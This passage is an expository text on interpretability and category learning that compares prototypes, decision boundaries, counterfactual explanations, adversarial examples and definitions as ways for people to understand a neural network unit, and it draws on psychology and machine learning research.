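Smith and Minda's finding about early learning is more directly relevant to machine concepts, because someone who studies a unit rarely spends hours on it. If she looks through a few dozen inputs in ten minutes, she may well form a rough prototype and overlook any exceptions among them.

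### Prototypes with criticisms

One remedy is to show people the cases that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo developed a method for this in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). It picks as prototypes a small set of real instances whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It then picks other instances, called criticisms, from where the two distributions still differ most, favouring ones that differ from each other. In a small pilot study, people sorted new pictures best when they had both prototypes and criticisms.

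A crude version, which picks the bar furthest from a group's average, shows how this could help with U. Among the bars that make U fire, that bar will lie close to (10, 0) or (0, 10), which shows people that a bar can make U fire even if it is extremely dim or extremely short. Among the bars that don't make U fire, whose average is (3.45, 3.45), the furthest is (10, 10). It is far from most of that group, so people who see it will want to know why it belongs there.

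The criticisms that reveal the exception come from the bars that don't make U fire. The idea of criticisms has had less influence than it deserves. In 2025, public browsers for sparse autoencoder features still showed mainly examples that activate each feature.

The method is also limited because "furthest" and "most different" depend on the space in which a program measures distance. This limit isn't apparent in U, because anyone can see that (10, 10) is odd among the bars. But when the examples are photographs, a criticism may be unusual in a way that the program measures and people can't see.

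### Networks that compare a picture with prototypes

Instead of looking for prototypes in a finished network, engineers can build a network that uses them. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which became popular for telling bird species apart. It turns a photograph into a grid of patches and gives each patch a position in representation space. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a position in the same space. For every prototype, the network computes a similarity to each patch:

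similarity = log((distance + 1) ÷ (distance + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and uses these scores to choose a species.

Near the end of training, the program moves each prototype to the position of the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The prototype, until then an abstract summary, becomes a real example that people can look at. The network's explanation then consists of pairs of pictures that match part of the bird being identified with a similar-looking part of a known bird.

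This works only if the parts that the network scores as similar also look similar to the person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network can give high similarity scores to parts that look different to people, and low scores to parts that look alike. In one experiment, they altered photographs that the network classified correctly so that a prototype would match the wrong part of the picture. They changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with a higher similarity score, and the species label stayed correct.

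They then tried this on 200 photographs for each of two networks, using the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93% for the other. This is a lenient measure of success, since moving a single prototype was enough. The attack also relies on carefully chosen noise that would not occur by accident.

The other experiment is more worrying because its conditions could easily arise in practice. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces in the images. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The three networks they trained were right for 80% to 82% of test pictures treated the same way, but for only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. Similarities to the prototypes also dropped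 sharply when the traces were gone, although the pictures looked the same to people.

So the networks had learned to use the traces to recognise species. A person who saw a prototype of a wing would assume that its shape or colour mattered, and nothing in the display would show otherwise. She would have the right prototype but not know which of its features count, which is the difficulty Mann describes for examples.

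Hoffmann and colleagues partly fixed both problems. Compressing a random half of the training pictures from every species brought accuracy on the originals back to 76% or more and made the similarities steadier. Training on deliberately altered pictures cut the success of the attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 20 percentage points. They don't reject prototype networks, and they point out that people can easily spot a silly match in a picture of a bird. A doctor who hopes to learn something new about a disease from such a network can't catch bad matches this way.

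Researchers have since built prototype networks, including ProtoViT in 2024, on newer designs. These networks remain an option for specialised image classifiers. The large language models that most people use in 2026 don't choose their answers by comparing inputs with stored prototypes, so they can't be explained this way.

### Images that maximise a unit's response

The extreme kind of prototype has the longest history in research on neural networks. Erhan and colleagues described in 2009 how to construct an input that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's value. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the value, and repeats both steps. Later work, especially by Olah and colleagues from 2017 onward, added constraints that made the pictures clearer.

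Suppose the program follows this procedure on U, starting at (7, 5). Length and brightness raise U's value equally, so the program increases both until it reaches (10, 8), where length is at its limit. It then increases brightness alone to (10, 9), where the value is 19. The next step would drop the value to 0, so (10, 9) is the final result.

If the program starts at (6, 6), it moves along the diagonal to (9, 9), where U's value is 18, and then steps into the odd corner. The value falls to 0 and small changes no longer affect it, so the program is stuck. A well-designed program would go back and display (9, 9), its best result so far. The person looking at the picture would never learn that the search had reached the exception.

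Even when the search succeeds, the peak reveals little about the rest of the concept. A unit that almost never fires, because it responds only to bars extremely close to (10, 9), could produce exactly the same picture as U.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They modified networks so that a unit behaved normally on photographs, but the images constructed for it showed unrelated patterns that the researchers had chosen. This is possible because the constructed images, and the noise from which the search begins, are so unlike photographs that a network can process them separately.

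Ordinary networks aren't designed to fool their users, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks they had not modified. These networks, too, processed the constructed images very differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that such images can be a reliable guide only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so a constructed image may still suggest a good hypothesis about a unit. But someone has to test the hypothesis on ordinary inputs, and for that purpose people in Borowski's experiment did better with photographs.

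The method is also awkward for language models, because a program can't change a word by small amounts the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar addressed this in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024) by repeatedly swapping words and keeping the versions that raise the response and still read like ordinary text. Most researchers who describe features of language models still start from passages of real text.

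### Averages inside language models

Recent work on language models has used the average more than the other two kinds of prototype. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues collected answers in which a model showed some trait, such as flattering the user, and answers in which it did not. They averaged the model's internal values over each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a feature direction that points from the typical non-flattering answer to the typical flattering one. When they shifted the internal values along this direction, the model flattered more.

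For U, the same subtraction gives (6.61, 6.61) − (3.45, 3.45), or about (3.15, 3.15). The two numbers are equal, which correctly shows that length and brightness count equally. But they don't show the odd corner, where more of both makes U stop firing.

A person can understand (3.15, 3.15) because U's inputs have two named features. The average over a language model's internal values is a list of thousands of numbers, and she can't tell what it means by looking at it. Chen and colleagues knew what their direction stood for because they had chosen the trait and collected the answers themselves. For a concept that nobody chose, the average is easy to compute, but people need instances or words to find out what it is typical of.

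## Decision boundaries: understanding a concept through where it stops

Someone who knows only the average bar that makes U fire has to guess how far from that average U keeps firing. Suppose she instead knows that (4.5, 5.5) and (8, 2) lie on the boundary, and that U fires for bars slightly longer or brighter than these. If she draws a straight line through the two points and predicts that U fires for every bar beyond it, she is right for 99% of bars, compared with 81% if she knew only the average.

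She does need to know which side is which, because "U fires" and "U does not fire" have the same boundary. Knowing the boundary also doesn't tell her what most instances are like. She could know exactly where a class of photographs stops without knowing which pictures in it are common.

### Do people learn boundaries?

Ashby and Gott (1988), in *Decision rules in the perception and categorization of multidimensional stimuli*, proposed that people who learn to sort things divide the space of possible things into regions and label each one. On this view, a person classifies a new thing by working out which region it falls in rather than by comparing it with remembered cases. In their experiments, individual participants' answers mostly fell on the correct sides of the best possible boundary, whether it depended on one feature or on two together.

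Under this theory, a person judging U estimates a bar's length plus brightness and answers "fires" if the total exceeds a remembered cut-off of 10. She makes mistakes because she misjudges the bar or misremembers the cut-off. If her errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit (about two-thirds of them are smaller than 1 unit), she answers "fires" 84% of the time for the bar (5, 6) and almost always for (8, 8). The person who remembered four bars answered "fires" for (5, 6) 62% of the time, because some of her memories favored that answer and others favored the opposite one.

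Both theories predict hesitation near the boundary, so psychologists have had to look for subtler differences between them. If people store only a boundary, they should forget how the features go together within each group. Thomas tested this in 1997 with two groups in which the features were strongly linked. After people had learned to sort the items, she gave them one feature and the group's name and asked for the other feature. Many gave the group's average, as if they had never noticed the link. But others used the link, and Nosofsky and Palmeri reported the same year that people's responses depended on how often they had seen an item, even when its distance from the boundary stayed the same.

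*Decision Boundaries in One-Dimensional Categorization* (Kalish and Kruschke, 1997) describes a case where the theories' predictions differ more sharply. In the experiment, 42 students sorted blue bars by length. Bars shorter than 40 pixels always belonged to group A and bars longer than 80 always belonged to group B, but those in between belonged to A 60% of the time. The best strategy is to answer "A" for everything up to 80 pixels. Someone with a single cut-off should switch abruptly from "A" to "B", while someone who remembers individual bars should give mixed answers throughout the overlap.

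No one used the best cut-off. The answers of 23 students changed gradually, over a range too wide for poor eyesight to explain, and 18 showed signs of a separate middle range with mixed answers. The remaining student's answers were too erratic to describe. In a second experiment with 47 students, six seemed to use a cut-off but put it in the wrong place. Kalish and Kruschke conclude that people use both rules and exemplars. But their groups of bars overlapped, so no boundary could have sorted every bar correctly. U gives a definite answer for every bar, which should make a cut-off easier to learn.

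People who learn a boundary are often best at classifying items that lie further from it than the prototype does. Goldstone and colleagues call such items caricatures. But with U, a person who knows only the diagonal boundary would be most confident about the bar furthest from it, (10, 10), and would misclassify it because it lies in the middle of the exception.

Psychologists still use boundary models, but now mostly to diagnose what someone has learned. *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems* (2025) fits several possible boundaries to each person's answers to see whether they relied on one feature, combined two or guessed. Researchers could do the same with people who study a machine concept. Someone who scores 75% on U may have learned that U responds to long bars but ignored brightness, and a fitted boundary would show this.

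### Cups, bowls and heaps

Many human concepts have no exact boundary to learn. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider relative to their depth, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no single width at which everyone switched. When Labov asked them to imagine food in the vessels, they started saying "bowl" at smaller widths.

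In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) traces the problem back to an ancient Greek puzzle. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. Repeating this step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. But in an experiment described in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, people who went through a series of gradually changing objects stopped applying the word somewhere around the borderline cases, though at different places.

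One way to model this is to treat the cut-off as variable, so that the probability of counting as tall rises smoothly with height instead of jumping at a single point. In Égré's example, the height at which a man counts as tall is 180 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then counts as tall with a probability of 84%, and a man of 175 cm with a probability of 16%.

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" has an exact cut-off and that people can't know where it is. This view is controversial because nothing seems to fix the cut-off. For U, the same view is plainly correct. The network's weights determine that U fires at a sum of 10.001 and not at 10, so anyone who hesitates over these bars doesn't know the answer. People therefore have to drop the habit of treating boundaries as vague, which serves them well with words. In *Cups and glasses*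 (1975), Andersen suggested that children pick up this habit late, and at first treat "cup" as if it had a sharp boundary.

A sharp machine boundary can't match a vague human one exactly, because people disagree and change their minds. If a classifier labels every vessel up to a certain width "cup", some people will reject some of its labels, whatever width it uses. The probabilities behind the labels can match people's judgments much more closely. An image classifier usually gives each class a probability and picks the highest, and its probability for "cup" could equal the share of people who would say "cup". In 2019, Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on the share of people who chose each label for an image. These classifiers did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than classifiers trained on single labels.

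Égré adds that vagueness doesn't entirely disappear when a classifier picks a label. Two classes may have nearly the same probability, or the highest probability may be very low, which suggests that the picture belongs to none of the classes. With only two classes, somebody has to decide what probability is high enough, and the answer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, a hospital may want to flag a scan even when the probability of a tumour is well below 50%.

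The human boundary also moves. Goldstone and colleagues note that after hearing several clear "ba" sounds, people hear a sound halfway between "pa" and "ba" as "pa", and after several clear "pa" sounds, they hear it as "ba". They think it is often simpler to suppose that people store no boundary, and that one appears wherever two categories compete equally. An image classifier's boundary between two classes arises in much the same way, because it lies wherever the scores for those classes are equal.

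### Near misses

Patrick Winston's program from 1970 learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. An arch was a block resting on two upright blocks. Winston also gave the program non-examples he called near misses, which failed in only one respect. In one of them, the two uprights touched. Everything else matched a real arch, so the program could infer that the uprights of an arch must not touch. The program would have learned nothing from a teapot, because a teapot differs from an arch in so many ways that any of them could be the reason it isn't one.

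The bars (8.9, 9.5) and (9.1, 9.5) are an especially informative pair for U. The second bar is only slightly longer, yet U does not respond to it. This pair alone shows that more light does not always help.

A near miss works because the learner can see the single difference and knows there are no others. Winston could guarantee this because he described the blocks to the program in a short list of facts and knew what an arch was. For an unfamiliar machine concept, a program has to search for near misses.

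### The task, the model and the model's errors

A person looking for where a classifier's "airplane" class stops may instead find where actual airplanes stop. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish these two boundaries. The task boundary divides inputs by their correct labels, and the model boundary divides them by the labels the model gives. The model's errors are the inputs between the two. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of how well people understand models and found that every quantitative measure tested knowledge of the task boundary, the model boundary or the model's errors.

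Suppose engineers had wanted U to fire for exactly the bars whose sum exceeds 10. The task boundary would be the diagonal, while the model boundary would also include the edges of the odd corner, and the corner itself would be U's error. In fact, nobody intended U to do anything, so it has only a model boundary. The same is true of most units and feature directions. But once somebody names a unit "airplane", people tend to predict when it fires from what they know about airplanes, which tells them where the category ends rather than where the unit stops firing.

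Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on explanations computed only from the model. A person can learn about the model boundary from them, but unless she has some knowledge of the task, she learns nothing about the task boundary or the model's errors beyond what she could already learn from the model's labels. The researchers imagine an alien who knows no human language and is learning how a model sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string with "sports", but can't judge whether the connection makes sense.

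To test how such knowledge affects people, they asked 242 participants to guess from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw a prediction, supposedly from a model, with the feature said to matter most highlighted. For 106 participants, the features were labeled only "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. People who expected education to matter more than age agreed 91% of the time when education was highlighted and 84% of the time when age was highlighted for the same predictions.

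These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and the researchers invented the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't test the proof directly. It does show that people rely more on a machine's answer when they know less. The proof is fairly encouraging for machine concepts that match no human task, because the model's boundary is then the only thing to learn.

### Counterfactual explanations

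A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed its classification. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues popularized the idea in 2017. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant that he would have got the loan if he had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant learns one point on the other side of the boundary, and the bank doesn't have to reveal anything else about its model.

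To find such a point, a program looks for the input that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (model's output − desired output)² + distance from the original input

The first part is large when the model's output is still wrong, and the second is large when the input has changed a lot. The number λ sets how much the first part counts. The program starts at the original input and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that reduces the total. If the model's output is still wrong at the end, the program raises λ and tries again.

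U stops firing at an output of 10, so we can look for the bar nearest to (6, 7) that gives this output. By straight-line distance, it is (4.5, 5.5), 2.12 units away. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the changes in each feature, because this tends to favour explanations that change only a few features. By that measure, (3, 7), (6, 4), (4, 6) and (4.5, 5.5) are all 3 units away, as are infinitely many bars between them. If a bar's length is fixed, as an applicant's age is, only (6, 4) remains. If a change in length counts twice as much as a change in brightness, the nearest bar by straight-line distance becomes (5.4, 4.6).

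All of these answers are correct, but each suggests a different reason why U fired. Someone who sees only (6, 4) may conclude that U detects bright bars. Mothilal and colleagues therefore had their program return several counterfactuals that differ from one another, which gives a better idea of the boundary's shape.

Counterfactuals could be very good at revealing U's exception. From (8.9, 9.5), raising the length by slightly more than 0.1 switches U off, while the diagonal boundary is 5.9 units away. For about 29% of the bars that make U fire, the nearest bar that doesn't is in the odd corner. A person who saw the true nearest counterfactual for five random bars that make U fire would have an 82% chance of discovering the exception, compared with 18% for someone who looked at twenty random bars.

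The usual search would not find it, though. U's value rises up to the edge of the corner, so a program that lowers the value step by step moves away from the corner. Starting at (8.9, 9.5), it ends at (4.7, 5.3) and reports that the bar would have to be much shorter and dimmer. To find the exception, the program would have to try changes that at first raise the value. It can easily do this when an input has two features, but it cannot try every direction in a photograph.

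People don't always learn much from counterfactuals, even when there are few features. In 2023, Celar and Byrne compared them with plain causal explanations ("your application failed because you asked for too much"). Participants judged the counterfactuals more helpful, but the counterfactuals didn't help them predict the system's decisions any better than the causal explanations did. Counterfactuals did improve the decisions people made for themselves.

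*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested which counterfactuals work best. Players fed imaginary aliens different combinations of plants, and the game then showed them a combination that would have had a better result. For some players, this was the better combination closest to their own. For others, it also had to resemble the model's training data, which many engineers consider more plausible. Players learned better from the closest combinations, although the two groups rated their experience about the same.

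In 2023, Delaney and colleagues showed people images that a computer had misclassified, such as handwritten digits, and asked them to change each image so that the computer would get it right. People made larger changes than they needed to cross the decision boundary, bringing the image closer to a typical member, or prototype, of the correct class.

The very different materials may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A player can see that one more leaf of a certain plant would have helped. In an image, the smallest change that alters the label may be a few scattered grey dots, which nobody would offer as an explanation. Delaney and colleagues also found that researchers had tested only about 7% of more than 100 counterfactual methods on people, so there is little evidence on which methods work well for images.

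### Boundaries that people can't see

For a photograph, the nearest counterfactual usually looks exactly like the original. For example, one classifier labeled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The altered photograph is a counterfactual explanation by definition, since a small change to the input changed the label, but comparing the two pictures teaches a person nothing about the classifier's concept of a gibbon. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

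Adversarial examples are easy to make because many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. A common input size for an image classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose a unit adds half of these numbers, subtracts the other half, and fires when the total is above average. If each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 64 steps, most of the differences cancel out, and the total varies by only about 25,000 steps from picture to picture (64 times the square root of 150,528). Changing every number by one step, always in the direction that raises the total, would be invisible to a person but would raise the total by 150,528, about six times its usual variation.

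So the boundary passes very close to almost every picture, in a direction that no one would think of. Real photographs are less random than these pictures, and real networks do more than add. But Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda image, argued that networks behave enough like sums for the same thing to happen. U doesn't have this problem because it has only two inputs, so changing each by 0.01 changes the sum by only 0.02.

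In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues gave a reason not to dismiss these invisible directions as flaws. They took small photographs in ten classes, altered each so that a classifier gave it another class, picked at random, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

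The new classifier could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so those changes must carry real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs. A person who leaves them out draws a simpler boundary than the network's and will be wrong wherever the network relies on them.

This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year by constructing some that fooled one classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors. People are also slightly sensitive to the changes. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two doctored versions of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the one doctored towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, but a slight preference in a forced choice is far too weak for anyone to learn a boundary from.

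Engineers can move the boundary further from the original images by training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best classifier got 74% of small photographs right under attack. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of these altered photographs right, because some of the changes made the picture look like something else. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore reflect flaws in the test rather than a difference between machines and people.

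A more recent proposal connects adversarial examples with superposition, in which a network packs many features into fewer units. If the direction for "cat" overlaps slightly with thousands of others, an attacker can add a little of each and change the cat reading a lot. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis found that reducing superposition in very small networks made them harder to fool, and that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. They confirmed only the second result in a full-sized image classifier. If they are right, the hidden directions are a side effect of how networks store concepts, and we should expect them in any network that has to store more features than it has units.

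The opposite mismatch occurs when a network treats inputs as the same and people don't. Feather and colleagues studied this in 2023 with networks for images and for sounds. They recorded the values of all the units at one stage of a network for, say, a picture of a dog. Then they adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same values at that stage, so the network gave both the same label. When the stage was late in the network, people usually couldn't recognise the new picture as anything.

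Other networks often couldn't recognise these pictures either, so much of the mismatch was specific to the network that had produced them. Training on adversarial examples made the pictures easier for people to recognise but didn't close the gap. This is a bigger problem than the panda for someone who wants to know where a "dog" class stops, because the class extends far into pictures that look like static, where they would never think to look for its boundary.

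One remedy is to search only among pictures that look natural. Augustin and colleagues did this in 2022 by using an image generator to make the changes, which produced counterfactuals that people can interpret, such as one animal with another's markings. These show a real part of the boundary, and probably the part that matters most for ordinary photographs. They can't show the rest, so someone who has studied only these has little basis for predicting what the classifier does with doctored pictures.

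A program can also use the boundaries and show people something else. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) defines an "internal decision boundary" as the place where a single unit switches on or off. Its program compares two pictures by counting the units that are on for one and off for the other. U adds one to the count for the bars (8.9, 9.5) and (9.1, 9.5), although they look almost the same.

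The pictures with the fewest differences from a photograph of people on a stage also showed people in stage-like places, whereas a search by ordinary distance in representation space returned a spider web and a dishrag. The program then picks out the units, typically 9 to 15, whose on-or-off states best distinguish the group from all other pictures. One group contained oboe players, a stage and a cocktail shaker, and Chang and colleagues describe what they share as "a person with a stick". The program used thousands of boundaries to sort the pictures, but people had to work out the concept from the examples.

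## Definitions: understanding a concept by stating its conditions

U fires if and only if a bar's length and brightness add up to more than 10, and at least one of them is no higher than 9. Someone who knows this full definition and can measure the bars can correctly predict whether U will fire for any of them, even if she has never seen a bar before.

Most people would want a shorter definition. "x + y exceeds 10" agrees with U on 99% of bars, but it leaves out the second condition and so is wrong about every bar in the odd corner. "Long and bright" is easier still, but it doesn't specify the boundary. A listener who takes it to mean that both values are above 7 will be right for 58% of bars, compared with 74% for cut-offs of 5 and 82% for cut-offs of 3. No other pair of equal cut-offs does noticeably better, because each pair either rejects long, dim bars such as (9.5, 1) or accepts many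 bars that don't make U fire.

### What the classical theory explains

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what all pious things share that makes them pious. He doesn't accept a list of pious people or actions, and he rejects the suggestion that piety is whatever the gods love. The classical theory holds that this kind of question has an answer for every complex concept, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains. The answer can't be circular, so "U fires for the bars that make it fire" doesn't count.

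Philosophers test a definition by looking for counterexamples. "A square is a four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes other rectangles. "A square is a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. The encyclopedia's preferred definition is "a four-sided regular figure", with a note that "regular" means having sides of equal length. But a rhombus has four equal sides and needn't be a square, so the definition works only if "regular" also requires equal angles.

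Laurence and Margolis point out how much the theory would explain if it were true. People would learn a concept by putting its conditions together, sort things by checking those conditions, and justify their judgments by citing them. For example, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap took "arthropod" to mean an animal with a segmented body and jointed legs, so anyone who has found these three features in a spider is justified in calling it an arthropod. The theory would also explain why knowing that Smith is a bachelor is enough to infer that he is a man, while knowing that he lifts weights is not.

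Definitions are also easy to combine. Suppose that another unit, V, fires when a bar is brighter than it is long. Someone who knows both definitions can combine them to work out that any bar that makes both units fire must have a brightness above 5, without having seen such a bar or knowing what a typical one looks like. We had no way to do this with prototypes in the pet fish example.

A definition is also easy to correct, because a single case can refute it. Suppose she believes that U fires whenever the sum exceeds 10. When she sees that (9.5, 9.5) doesn't make U fire, she knows that her definition is false and needs another condition. If she had only the average bar, the same observation would give her little reason to revise her view, since (9.5, 9.5) isn't typical.

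### Why most psychologists gave it up

The most obvious problem is that people have looked for definitions for well over two thousand years and found very few. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed how hard it is to define even the verb "paint". Covering something with paint isn't enough, because if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, nobody has painted them. Adding that a person must do it isn't enough either, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes hasn't painted them. Requiring her to do it on purpose still doesn't work, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, and Fodor says that he was painting a picture on the ceiling rather than painting the ceiling. Even if we add that covering the surface must be the main intention, the definition fails when Michelangelo dips his brush, since he intends to cover its tip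 with paint but isn't painting it.

Laurence and Margolis suspect that the last examples only sound odd and don't show that the definition is false. But definitions of concepts that philosophers have studied much harder, such as knowledge, also face counterexamples. For a long time the leading definition of knowledge was "justified true belief". Suppose Henry watches McEnroe win the Wimbledon final on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. In fact the cameras have failed and Henry is watching a recording of last year's final, while McEnroe is winning this year's as well. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but few people would say that he knows it.

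Defenders reply that a long search for definitions doesn't show there are none to find, and that scientists haven't finished studying electrons either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that nearly all physicists agree on the basics of their subject, whereas philosophers still disagree about whether freedom requires being able to do otherwise.

Another objection is that people don't seem to use definitions when they sort things. They recognise typical members of a category fastest, though every member meets the definition equally well. Georges Rey replied in 1983 that looking like a bird is different from being one, which is much like Armstrong and colleagues' point about grandmothers.

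There is also little sign that people use definitions when they process words. On most accounts "convince" means "cause to believe", so if people understood words through their definitions, "convince" should take more work to understand than "believe". Walter Kintsch had people listen for a speech sound that came just after one word or the other, and they noticed it equally fast in both cases. This isn't decisive, because people may handle a familiar definition as a single unit or use it only when they draw inferences.

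A vague concept can still be defined, because the definition can be vague in the same cases. For example, "a cat that is black" defines "black cat", and both are vague for the same cats. Mistaken beliefs are a harder problem for definitions, as with the man who thought he had arthritis, a disease of the joints, in his thigh. If people's central beliefs defined their concepts, those who once believed smallpox was a punishment from God would have been right about some other disease rather than wrong about smallpox.

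Some philosophers, including Frank Jackson and Christopher Peacocke, still defend qualified versions of the classical theory, but hardly any psychologists do.

Machine concepts avoid the most serious of these objections. By definition, some function of the machine fixes a machine concept's value for every input, so the network's calculation already gives necessary and sufficient conditions. But people lack a version of these conditions that is short enough to use and written in terms they understand. Rey's reply is also much more convincing for U than for birds, because U has exact conditions no matter how the people who study it sort bars.

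People have to run the network to find these conditions, because imagining the bar (9.5, 9.5) does not show them whether U fires. A philosopher, by contrast, can test a definition of knowledge by imagining Henry and asking what she would say about him. In this respect a definition of U is more like "water is H₂O", which chemists discovered, than like "a bachelor is an unmarried man".

### Rules in people's heads

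People learn some categories by rule, even if they don't have definitions of games or birds. In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed that people look for a simple rule, accept one that mostly works, and memorise a few exceptions. Different people may settle on different rules.

A learner in Medin and Schaffer's experiment might sort the nine cards by one feature that gives the right category for seven of them, and remember the other two as exceptions. She needs to remember only two or three of their features to recognize them. Another learner might start from a different feature and end up with different exceptions. Both sort all nine cards correctly, but they may disagree about new ones.

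Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) extended this to things that vary by degree in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*. They reanalysed an experiment with circles of four sizes, each with a line inside at one of four angles. People learned to sort seven of the sixteen circles and then judged all sixteen. The new model accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the average answers, and an exemplar model accounted for 97.8%, so the averages hardly distinguished between the two theories.

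Individual answers were more revealing. The researchers examined how each of 122 successful learners classified the nine unfamiliar circles. They compared their rule-plus-exception model with a hypothetical one that predicted every average exactly but treated all learners as alike. The hypothetical model explained only 46% of the variation in how common the different answer patterns were, while the rule-plus-exception model explained 82%. The two most common patterns, shown by about a third of the learners, are what we would expect from people who thought "it's in group B if the line is nearly horizontal" and remembered one circle as an exception. People's rules varied more when the researchers switched to ellipses that differed in shape and brightness, which were harder to describe in a simple phrase. This suggests that people prefer rules they can easily put into words.

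Nosofsky and Palmeri accept that the model has limits, and they wanted to combine it with memory for exemplars, not replace exemplar theory. An earlier comparison, *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, had found that each kind of model missed some of the patterns individuals produced. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people tend to use rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when items are distinct.

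This theory's basic rules compare one feature with a cut-off, but U's rule adds two features together. The theory therefore fits U less well than U's structure, a rule with an exception, suggests. Someone who used the rule "U fires for bars longer than 5" would be right 74% of the time and would have far too many exceptions to memorise.

Her difficulty is that length and brightness have no common unit. We can add them because we gave each a scale from 0 to 10, but someone who only looks at the bars has no obvious way to say that a bar's length "plus" its brightness is large. In *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning*, Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues (1998) proposed that people have two systems for learning categories, which compete to produce the answer. One tries out rules that people can put into words. The second, which learns categories like this one,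 works more like learning a physical skill and depends on the brain's caudate nucleus. If this is right, someone could learn through practice to predict U quite well without being able to define it.

In 2001, Waldron and Ashby found that a second task requiring attention and memory interfered more with learning simple rules than with learning complex ones. This suggests that people have more than one learning system, because with a single system the distraction should do more harm to the harder task. But Nosofsky and Kruschke argued in 2002 that an exemplar model with a single system could produce the same result. Ashby and Ell replied that the versions of that model that fitted the accuracy scores made wrong predictions about other parts of the data.

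In 2011, Newell, Dunn and Kalish reviewed the evidence for separate systems and found most of it unconvincing. Supporters reply that the evidence no longer comes from behaviour alone. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, a handbook chapter Ashby co-wrote, draws on brain imaging, patients with brain damage and recordings from single cells. The number of systems matters little here, because both sides agree that people can sort items well without being able to state a rule. Good predictions about a unit therefore don't show that someone can define it.

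To state a rule, people often have to invent the terms first. Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023), in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, give the example of John Snow, who in 1854 was trying to find what distinguished the Londoners who had cholera. He found the answer only when he began to describe people by which pump their water came from. Weitnauer and colleagues studied the same ability with puzzles in which people have to find the rule that separates two small groups of drawings. Placing similar drawings side by side made the rule harder to find when they came from the same group but easier when they came from different groups, which is a further reason to show people near misses.

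### Formulas and trees fitted to a machine

A program can also do the searching by running many inputs through the network, recording the answers, and looking for a short formula or set of rules that gives the same answers. A common form is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. To build one, the program finds the question that best separates the inputs that make the unit fire from those that don't, then repeats this within each of the two groups. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik pointed out that a program studying a network can make more examples when it runs short, by running new inputs through the network.

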